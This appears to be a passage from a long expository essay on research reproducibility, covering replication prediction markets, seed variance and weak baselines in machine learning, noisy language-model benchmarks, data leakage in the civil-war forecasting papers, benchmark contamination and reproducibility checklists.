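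SCORE's other human team, the repliCATS project, used structured group discussion. Participants read a paper and privately gave their reasons and their lowest, highest and best estimates of the chance that its claim would replicate. They then saw the group's answers, discussed them and privately revised their own. The project combined the revised estimates mathematically. A good argument can therefore persuade several people, whereas traders in a market see only that the price has moved.

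*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results of 37 replications. Each team's accuracy depended on how the forecasts were scored. The median was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, and the best results were 76% and 78% respectively. The Center for Open Science's summary swaps the two best figures. The discrepancy hardly matters, because an accuracy of 73% on 37 outcomes has a margin of error of about 14 points. The best figures also overstate accuracy, since nobody could have known in advance which scoring method would do best. The teams tied on another measure, as either team's forecasts would typically have correctly ranked a claim that replicated against one that did not 76% of the time.

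An earlier test of the repliCATS method was less encouraging. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) compares experienced participants, mostly graduate students and researchers, with undergraduate beginners. After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% of claims correctly and the beginners 69%. Because 19 of the 29 replications succeeded, predicting success every time would have scored 66%. Neither group's estimates correlated significantly with the outcomes. The experienced participants were not specialists in the papers' subjects, so the results do not rule out that subject expertise helps.

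In 2019, before the forecasts of individual claims began, Gordon and colleagues also surveyed researchers about replication rates for SCORE as a whole. The 226 respondents predicted on average that 49% of claims would replicate, almost exactly what SCORE later found. Their predictions for separate fields were much less accurate. They expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and education and psychology the lowest, at 42% each. In SCORE, education had the highest rate and economics the lowest, though the samples from both fields were small. Respondents also expected newer papers to replicate more often, but SCORE found no significant trend. They may have predicted the overall rate accurately because they knew it from earlier projects.

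### Automating the forecasts

Three other SCORE teams built AI systems to forecast replicability. One used a market in which software agents traded, and the others used features of the papers, including the structure of their arguments. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The teams had designed them to predict the judgements of human experts, so even a system that predicted those judgements perfectly would have repeated the experts' mistakes.

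Earlier models had seemed more promising. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on data from four large replication projects and tested them on findings held back from the same data. Papers from other fields and journals are a harder test, because a pattern that holds among laboratory experiments may not hold among studies of census data.

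Adding people to an automated market has not clearly helped. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, had 97 researchers trade alongside software agents on 30 SCORE claims, using the logarithmic rule. The agents had learned from 402 earlier replication outcomes. On their own, they priced every claim between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that all 30 would replicate, and were correct on 17. The mixed markets were correct on 16. They had a smaller average error than the agents alone in four of the six fields, but with five claims per field, one surprising result could change which had the smaller error.

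The Center for Open Science then let anyone try to predict whether claims would replicate, in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, they were given details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, its effect size and p-value, and had to return a probability of replication.

The organisers judged these probabilities by their Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.80 scores 0.04 if the replication succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. The market on 28 classic findings scored 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone would get by always forecasting 0.50.

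The Brier score has three components:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is high when forecasts don't match the rates at which claims replicate. Resolution is high when the forecasts separate claims with high replication rates from claims with low ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall replication rate and peaks at 0.25 when half the claims replicate.

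In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, half replicate. A forecaster gives 50 of the claims a probability of 0.70, and 35 of these replicate. The forecaster gives the other 50 a probability of 0.30, and 15 replicate. Calibration is perfect, resolution is 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.21. If the forecaster had given the same two groups 0.90 and 0.10, overconfidence would have produced a calibration error of 0.04 and raised the Brier score to 0.25, the same as giving every claim a probability of 0.50.

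| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Gap in replication rate between the fifths with the highest and lowest forecasts | 4 points | about 45 points | 32 points |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

These results use each team's best set of forecasts, which in the first round meant the best of up to three. Even with that advantage, no team in the first round did better than a constant forecast of 0.50. In the second round, teams could also train on the first round's outcomes, and their forecasts improved greatly. But the Center for Open Science wants scores consistently below 0.20 before it would consider automated forecasts workable for helping to evaluate research.

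In the third round, the teams could still separate strong claims from weak ones, although less well. Overconfidence was a bigger problem, as the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates of earlier rounds. That can explain only part of the decline, because raising otherwise well-calibrated forecasts by 10 percentage points adds just 0.01 to the Brier score. The claims also came from a project on health behaviour instead of SCORE, so patterns the teams had learned from SCORE may not have carried over. Chance played a larger part too. The well-calibrated forecaster in the example, whose expected score is 0.21, would score above 0.25 about 8% of the time with 41 claims, but less than 1% of the time with 130.

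Of these explanations, the change of source matters most for anyone who wants to use such forecasts, because a funder would need them for new kinds of research, which have few past replications to learn from.

### Thin trading, insiders and surface cues

A market price is less informative when there is little trading behind it. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' markets, between 37 and 56 people traded on each finding, making an average of 95 trades per finding in the first batch and 68 in the second. With so few trades, prices can depend on a few people's last bets. Replication Markets planned to reduce this noise by averaging prices over the second half of the trading period. However, averaging cannot add information that none of the traders had, and in several of Chakravorti and colleagues' markets a fair number of participants made no trades.

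A member of a replication team could bet after seeing early data. This would make the price more accurate, but traders would seem better at judging papers than they are. The replicator would also have a financial interest in the result, which undermines the independence of the check. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked people at sign-up whether they belonged to the replication team or had inside information, and excluded one team member, but this method relies on honest answers.

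Forecasters who know little about a subject can still do better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Much of what makes replication predictable therefore seems to be superficial, namely how plausible a claim sounds and how small its p-value is. Many of the 41 features that Chakravorti and colleagues extracted for their agents are also superficial, such as where a paper appeared and which funders it acknowledged.

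Such cues work because most past papers were written without a replication forecaster in mind. If a good forecast brought publication or funding, researchers would learn what raises it. They could make a surprising claim sound more ordinary, or keep analysing until the p-value fell below .005 instead of .05. The stricter threshold would do little to stop an AI agent that can run hundreds of analyses. With 500 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one p-value below .005 is 92%. A forecaster trained on older papers would treat that p-value as strong evidence.

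### Choosing what to replicate

Forecasts might be most useful for deciding which claims to test. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* argues that replication is most useful when a claim is important and its reliability is in doubt. For example, if a school system is about to adopt a teaching method, and traders in a prediction market put the chance that the supporting study will replicate at 50%, a new test could change the decision. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested whether this approach is feasible by using a market to help select which studies to replicate.

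Once prices determine whose claims are checked, authors have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of replicating and its author wants to avoid a test. In the worked example, an author who pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.70 would lose about 9 points on average, even if the replication went ahead. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but only if they noticed the change and expected someone to test the claim.

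Every claim needs some chance of being selected for replication, including those with high prices. If traders know that nobody will replicate a claim priced at 0.95, they earn nothing by correcting the price, and a false claim can keep that price indefinitely. Payouts also have to be larger for claims that are less likely to be selected. A bet on a claim with a 1% chance of being tested is worth a twentieth as much as the same bet on a claim with a 20% chance. Paying 100 points per winning share in the first case and 5 in the second would make the two equally attractive, but the sponsor might occasionally owe a very large amount.

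Selecting claims for replication at random also tests the forecasts. Organisers who replicated only claims priced near 0.50 would never learn whether claims priced at 0.90 replicate 90% of the time. In the challenge's third round, the high-confidence forecasts went most wrong, and the organisers could see this only because those claims had been replicated too. The same reasoning supports random audits of automated research, whose producers could adapt to a fixed forecasting rule much faster than human authors do.

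## Machine learning: random seeds, tuning and weak baselines

A machine learning experiment is often a computer program, so a verifier can repeat it more exactly than any study of cells or people, but an exact repeat can still be almost useless as a check. Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting values, and a number called the random seed fixes them. *GzDRL* (2026) describes software for training robot controllers in simulation. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical controllers, all scoring 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. A verifier who kept the original seed would get 18.43 every time and would not see that another seed could easily have given 17 or 19.

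Scores also depend on the order in which the model sees its training examples, which examples the researchers set aside for testing, and the hardware and software. Tuning also affects scores. Before training, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and they usually try several values.

The rewarded claim is normally that a new method beats an existing one, called the baseline, on a shared test called a benchmark. The gap in scores may be noise, or the baseline may have scored lower than it should. Either way, an exact rerun will reproduce the gap.

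### The warnings before language models

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed. They then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The averages looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of .0016. That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered whole learning curves, whose successive points are not independent, but the difference was still large enough to mislead a reader. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every paper on deep reinforcement learning that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

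The choice of implementation made an even bigger difference. Three published implementations of the same algorithm, with networks of the same size, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A researcher who happened to use the third as a baseline would have found it very easy to beat.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the sources of variation in results on five tasks, including image recognition and text classification. They trained each model 200 times for each source, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The model's starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples had a similar effect. To study tuning, they ran each automated search for good settings 20 times, and randomness in the search caused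 about as much variance as the starting weights. The combined variation from all these sources was about as large as the typical published improvement on a benchmark.

In simulations based on these measurements, comparing one run of each method declared a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements large enough to matter. More runs help, but only if they are independent. Researchers usually tune a method once and then train it with several seeds, so every run shares the luck of that one search. If k runs each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is:

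σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρσ²

The first term shrinks as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, 100 runs are worth only about two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this when they varied only the starting values, which was then considered good practice. Tuning afresh for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for tuning once. Tuning once but varying everything else, including the data split and data order, took no extra time and made 100 runs worth between two and 100 independent ones, depending on the task.

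Careful statistics cannot fix a comparison with a weak baseline. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 papers from leading conferences that used neural networks to recommend items such as products or articles. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. They compared these seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, after trying 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven often lost to the simple methods. The seventh beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

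On one data set, recommending the same list of most popular items to every user put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. The paper presenting the neural method did not report how the baselines were tuned. On that paper's other two data sets, the best simple method won by only about 1.5 percentage points, which could be noise. But the paper had claimed that a more complicated method was better, and even a tie undermines that claim. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues extended the work in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) and found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

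### Three points on a thirty-question test

Research on language models has repeated many of these mistakes. A popular benchmark, AIME'24, consists of 30 questions from a mathematics competition. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so a reported gain of 3 points amounts to one more correct answer. If a model can answer half of all questions of this kind, the standard error of its score on 30 of them is √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 percentage points, so scores from 32% to 68% would be unsurprising.

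A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so its score changes between evaluations even if nobody retrains it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine small models 20 times each, and scores on AIME'24 varied by up to 15 points. They also ran the same models on five computer clusters and found differences of up to 8 points. Some of that is probably chance, since given the typical spread between runs, ten-run averages from five clusters would differ by about 4 points even if the clusters were identical.

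They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on small benchmarks. This makes the score on a benchmark's own questions more precise, but it does less to improve the estimate of how the model would do on other questions. One of their models, R1-Distill, averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between evaluations. The standard error of a single evaluation, including the variation from the choice of questions, is 8.3 points, so only about a third of the variance comes from the model's changing answers and the rest comes from which questions are on the test. Averaging ten evaluations would reduce the standard error for new questions only to 6.9 points, and reducing it much further would require a longer test.

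Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested R1-Distill models that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy over ten evaluations on the 2024 questions and on the 2025 questions.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting point | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
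| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but none held up. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that only DeepScaleR had clearly improved across benchmarks, which seems slightly too harsh. They emphasised that most of the gains fell within the range of R1-Distill's individual scores, but an average of ten scores is about three times as precise as a single score. STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME'24 is significant in an ordinary t-test on their figures (p = .02), though they report no significant improvement. Its lead on the 2025 questions is under 2 points and could easily be chance. The training may have helped with the older questions without making the model much better at mathematics.

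When teams applied reinforcement learning to a model that had not already learned from worked solutions, accuracy on a test of 500 problems rose from 64% to between 77% and 79%, so the study did not find that the method fails in general. All the models in the study were small, which makes the results weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### The best of five seeds

Retraining a model takes much more compute than repeating an evaluation, and it adds noise that repeated evaluations of one trained model can't measure. If scores are normally distributed across training seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a researcher reports the best of five seeds, the reported score will on average be about 3.5 points too high, because the largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the baseline gets only one run, a method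 that changes nothing will on average appear to gain about 3.5 points. A verifier who reruns the winning seed will reproduce the gain, but one who trains with a new seed will on average find none.

The choice of random seed can affect a reported result even when nobody cheats. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes a variant of reinforcement learning and reports results for three seeds, including two that are less favorable to its method. Without those two, readers couldn't see how much the results varied. With the seed used for the main experiment, the new method solved 8.6% of competition problems on a single attempt, compared with 7.6% for the baseline. With the other two seeds, it trailed the baseline by 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. When each model had 256 attempts at a problem, the new method led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points, though the main seed again gave the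 largest gain.

The number of seeds a claim needs depends on the noise and the size of the gain. To detect a gain of δ with 80% power at the usual .05 threshold, each method needs about this many seeds:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the number of seeds needed per method when the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Few researchers could run that many, but less noisy measurements need far fewer. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averages scores over six benchmarks, with 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the standard deviation between seeds to about half a point. Its gain of roughly 2 points appeared with all three seeds at both model sizes. Three seeds are reasonable evidence at that noise level but would be nearly useless with a standard deviation of 5 points, so requiring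 a fixed number of seeds makes little sense.

Varying only the seed may also miss most of the variation in scores. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports an experiment that combined three separate samples of training data with eight seeds each. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in scores. Most of the variance came from the data sample and from differences between runs that neither factor explained. As in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, a researcher who varied only the seed would have been far too confident in the results.

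### Baselines that scored too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which made surprising claims. One reported that random rewards raised a model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 28.8 points from rewarding correct answers. In most of the papers, the model's reported score before training was well below what its developer or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In several, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

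They suspect that the original models lost marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics, such as an unfamiliar answer format or a limit that cut off long answers. Reinforcement learning could then raise the score by teaching the model to suit the test. Their evidence is limited because they compared published figures instead of rerunning the models, and some of the developer's figures came from prompts that included worked examples. Prabhu also co-wrote the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

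Later work supports the explanation but also finds real gains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly improved formatting. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41% even under lenient marking, a modest improvement in reasoning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning can add new abilities when earlier training barely covered the task and the practice problems are near the limit of what the model can do. The understated baselines are therefore a much better reason to doubt particular papers than to dismiss reinforcement learning.

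A software bug can also make a baseline too low, even when the people who ran it were careful. The standard way to train a model to reason is to have it learn first from worked solutions and then through reinforcement learning. Several groups claimed better results from mixing the two stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of the apparent advantage to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. DeepSpeed splits each batch of examples into pieces to save memory, and should add up what the model learns from all of them. From September 2024, it used only the first piece when a common memory-saving option was turned on. The bug affected the baselines but not the new methods, which ran on different software.

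Fixing this and a smaller bug raised the first-stage baseline from 48.3 to 54.0. The full two-stage method then averaged 57.0 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. Another paper was unaffected by the bugs but used poor settings for its baseline. Better settings cut its apparent advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1. Limozin and colleagues trained their own method with three seeds but reran two of the rival methods only once each because of the cost. Their 3.8-point lead is measured against the rival's published score, so it does not depend on those reruns. One mixed method still did better on tests outside mathematics.

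An independent team that reran the faulty baselines with the same library would have got the same wrong numbers. Limozin and colleagues found the problem by comparing different software. Similarly, a replication of the power-pose experiment had to change the procedure to avoid a flaw in the original.

Poor tuning can exaggerate the gains reported across an entire line of research. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser, or rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Many papers claim that newer optimisers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast. When every optimiser was carefully tuned, the best newer ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters,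 but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Equal tuning does not resolve every disagreement, though. Another group's benchmark ranked the leading optimisers differently, which Wen and colleagues attribute largely to its smaller batches of training data.

### What the remedies cost

Suppose one training run costs $1 million and a paper compares one new method with one baseline. The table gives the approximate training cost of each remedy.

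| Procedure | Training bill | Does it need a separate verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | $2 million | No |
| Ten evaluations of each trained model | $2 million | No, but anyone with the models can do it |
| Three seeds for each method | $6 million | No, if the producer reports every run |
| 16 seeds for each method | $32 million | No, if the producer reports every run |
| 35 settings for each method | $70 million | Not strictly, but the producer has little reason to tune the baseline well |
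| Someone else reruns the baseline with three seeds | $3 million on top of the original bill | Yes |

Repeated evaluation takes so little compute that there is little excuse for omitting it. It requires the trained models, so Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release them along with the individual answers behind each score. To account for variation across seeds, the producer should report an interval for the difference between the methods. With three runs that interval will often be wide, and when each run costs $1 million, many real improvements will remain unproven.

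Researchers can use much less compute by tuning small models and extrapolating the settings to large ones, as Wen and colleagues did for their largest models. This can expose a neglected baseline, but it cannot establish the gain at full size, because the gain can shrink as models grow. In their results, most of the advantage at 0.1 billion parameters had disappeared by 1.2 billion.

A verifier could also choose a new seed after the producer has finished and run the experiment once. This would be a poor test of one paper, because with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 3.5-point fall is not unusual for an honestly reported run. But across 50 papers, an average fall of 3.5 points would be strong evidence that authors were reporting their best seeds.

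Many producers already rerun baselines themselves. *DyJR* (2026) compares its method with three others, using three runs of each in the same software, and acknowledges that three runs give only limited information about the variation. This is better than copying scores from earlier papers, but the producer still decides when the baseline is good enough, and every improvement to it makes the new method look worse. A verifier doesn't have this conflict of interest, but one who hopes to refute the paper could tune only the baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues are open to this criticism because they kept the neural methods' published settings while searching for the best settings for the simple ones. Giving both methods the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, would avoid this problem.

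Verifiers also need a record of the runs that the producer did not report. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 automated research systems, most of them built on language models. They found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. With the code alone, an outsider may be able to rerun the reported experiment but cannot tell how many others the system tried first.

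## Data leakage, and the checklists meant to prevent it

Researchers normally test a predictive model on cases kept out of its training, because a model can do well on its training cases by memorising them. Data leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use gets into the training or selection of a model, which makes its test score too high. Extra seeds and better baselines do not remove the error, because it affects every run. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) examines how leakage affects research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim.

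### How the answers get into the training data

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare disease. To give a model more examples of the disease, a researcher copies those 50 records until each appears ten times, then splits all the records at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Almost every sick patient in the test set is also in the training set, since the chance that a patient's other nine copies all landed in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can score well by matching test records to copies in its training data. Splitting the records first and copying only within the training set would prevent this.

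Leakage can also occur when a predictor is a proxy for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. A doctor who already knows that a patient takes these drugs doesn't need the prediction. Splitting the data correctly wouldn't fix this problem.

In other cases, the training set includes data from the same people as the test set, or from a later time. One study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue, but images of the same patient appeared in both sets. Similarly, a model that forecasts events in 1990 should not be trained on data from 1995.

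Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage:

| Cause | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training cases |
| | Preprocessing all the data together | Copying rare cases before the split |
| | Choosing predictors on all the data | Keeping the genes that best predict the outcome in all patients, then splitting |
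| | Duplicates | The same record is in both sets |
| Illegitimate predictors | Proxy for the outcome | Blood-pressure drugs |
| Test cases that don't match the claim | Training on the future | Using 1995 data to forecast 1990 |
| | Related cases | Images of one patient in both sets |
| | Biased test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last type fits the definition only loosely, because a biased test sample need not give the model any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not call it leakage, but they include it because it also produces misleading correlations and inflated scores.

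Their 2023 paper drew on 22 reviews, which had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list at Princeton University that the two researchers last updated in May 2024, covers 41 reviews that found 648 affected papers across 30 fields. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of them. The 20 reviews that also report how many papers they examined found problems in 560 of 1,014, or 55%. This rate can't be generalized to all research that uses machine learning, because reviewers may have looked where they expected trouble. But most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they probably missed some errors.

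Leakage also occurs in papers published by prestigious journals. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a cancer paper published in *Nature* in 2020 was cited more than 600 times before anyone found its leakage.

### The civil-war forecasts

Political scientists have long studied why civil wars begin using logistic regression, which weights predictors such as national income and combines them into a probability. Several recent papers claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, were far better at predicting war. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) examined 12 papers on civil-war prediction with complete shared code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models.

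The first of these papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), had a test set that was missing more than 95% of its values, including every value for 70 of the 90 predictors. The team filled the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values from the rest of the data. But they imputed the training and test sets together, and they included the outcome, whether a war had begun, in the imputation. The imputed values therefore differed between cases of war and peace, and the random forest could infer the outcome from them.

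The table shows each model's AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher risk than a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The three logistic regressions use sets of predictors from earlier research.

| Model | Published | Rerun with the error | Error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression, Hegre and Sambanis | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
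| Logistic regression, Collier and Hoeffler | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression, Fearon and Laitin | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The leak helped every model, but the random forest most. Imputation had given many of the peaceful cases values within a narrow range. A random forest can learn such a range, while logistic regression can learn only that a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan also simulated the error with a single predictor that averages one unit higher in war than in peace. With complete data, no method could classify more than about 69% of such cases correctly. When they deleted values and filled them in with the faulty imputation, measured accuracy rose with the share of values deleted.

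The corrected scores don't show that logistic regression is better. The test set contained only 19 outbreaks of war, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.07, and almost all the data are still imputed. Two later papers that reused Muchlinski's imputed data set provide a better comparison, because far less of their data was missing. In one, correcting the imputation lowered the best random forest's score from 0.91 to 0.75 and raised logistic regression's from 0.77 to 0.79. In the other, the complex models' advantage shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

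The fourth paper used proxies for the outcome, including other researchers' counts of the civil wars in progress. Without these proxies, the accuracy of its leading model fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome was 97.5% accurate.

A verifier who reran Muchlinski's code unchanged would have got 0.95 instead of 0.94 for the random forest and probably declared the headline result reproduced. Two published critiques of the paper also missed the error, which remained in the revised code the authors released in reply. One of those critiques was among the four flawed papers, because its author had reused the imputed data.

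Kapoor and Narayanan found the leak by tracing the data through the code and then changing the faulty step. They say nobody could have caught the errors in any of the four papers by reading the text, so without shared code the errors would probably still be unknown. One discrepancy remains unexplained because Muchlinski's team had not released the code that produced it. The original data had no record of whether a war began in 777 rows, and Muchlinski's version listed them all as peace.

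A verifier with the code can also shuffle the outcomes before the first step and rerun the whole analysis. A sound analysis should then do no better than chance on average, so a high score suggests that preprocessing has leaked the outcomes. This test would miss a proxy such as blood-pressure drugs, because shuffling also breaks the link between the drugs and the outcome.

### Benchmark contamination

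This problem is much harder to check for in language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and answers. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out. This is benchmark contamination, a case of duplicates in Kapoor and Narayanan's classification. Researchers can search their own data for duplicates, but outsiders cannot do this when a company keeps its training data private. Rerunning the benchmark does not reveal the contamination, because it reproduces the same inflated score.

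One indirect test for contamination is to compare a model's scores on old questions with its scores on new ones, which are less likely to be in its training data. The AIME results that Hochlehnert and colleagues published in 2025 allow a rough comparison. R1-Distill and the five models built from it all scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would harder questions in 2025. The tests are also so short that each difference has a standard error of about 10 points. Because the six models answered the same questions and five were built from the sixth, their results are not six independent pieces of evidence. A better test would use many more new questions, matched to the old ones in difficulty.

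### What the checklists ask

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes its three parts: a code submission policy, a community challenge to reproduce papers, and a checklist that authors completed on submission. NeurIPS introduced all three together, so a later rise in code sharing could not be credited to the checklist alone.

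The conference still used a checklist in 2025. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to questions about topics such as code, experimental settings and error bars, and briefly justified each answer. Reviewers could see the answers but, unlike data editors at economics journals, did not have to run anything to check them.

Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet specifically to detect leakage. Its 21 questions require researchers to argue that the test data played no part in building the model, that every predictor is legitimate, and that the test cases match the scientific claim. They report that the sheet would have exposed the leakage in all four civil-war papers, but they already knew what the errors were when they tried it. For the sheet to catch the error in review, Muchlinski's team would have had to describe the imputation accurately without realising it was a mistake,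 and a referee would have had to spot the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the sheet depends on expertise, that false answers could reassure referees, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) covers the reporting of machine learning studies more broadly. Nineteen researchers from computer science, social science, biomedicine and other fields agreed on its 32 questions and accompanying guidelines. It is intended for authors planning a study, referees reviewing one and journals enforcing standards. The Princeton University template suggests that authors and referees decide which items are relevant. That is sensible for a list serving so many fields, but it also makes it easier for authors to skip awkward questions.

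### Errors that remain

Two recent studies measured problems in published papers, including many of the omissions that checklists are supposed to prevent. Neither study compared similar papers written with and without a checklist, which would be the fairest test of one.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles that reported experiments with language models at two 2024 software engineering conferences. Thirty-five provided no code or data, and 15 more provided too little to be usable. Eight did not name the model. Only 29 gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

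The team limited its reruns to studies that used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of these seemed complete, but only five had materials that the team could run. It repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the middle 95% of its results.

| Task in the original study | Published figures inside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
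| Translating computer code | None of 2 | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing search patterns for text | 5 of 26 | Mostly not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Organising software logs | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

None of the five studies reproduced completely. Some of the gaps were large, as in the first study, which reported that 79.9% of its translations from Python worked, while the reruns ranged from about 46% to 55%. Other gaps hardly matter. In the study of software logs, one published score of 0.881 counted as a failure because the reruns fell between 0.896 and 0.902. An experiment with very stable results can easily fail this standard, just as a very precise replication can fail some of SCORE's criteria.

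Outsiders could not confirm most of this work about a year later, often for reasons that a completed and accurate checklist would have revealed, such as missing scripts. The original figures may still be correct. OpenAI had withdrawn some of the models, and several studies had not recorded the exact version, so Angermeir and colleagues sometimes had to guess. They also chose not to ask the original authors for help, to stay independent.

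Inspecting the materials was not enough either. Some of the articles carried a "Reusable" badge, which conferences award under Association for Computing Machinery rules after reviewers examine the code and data. A year later, half of the articles with the badge did not meet its requirements. Some of the materials may have worked during the review and stopped working as other software changed.

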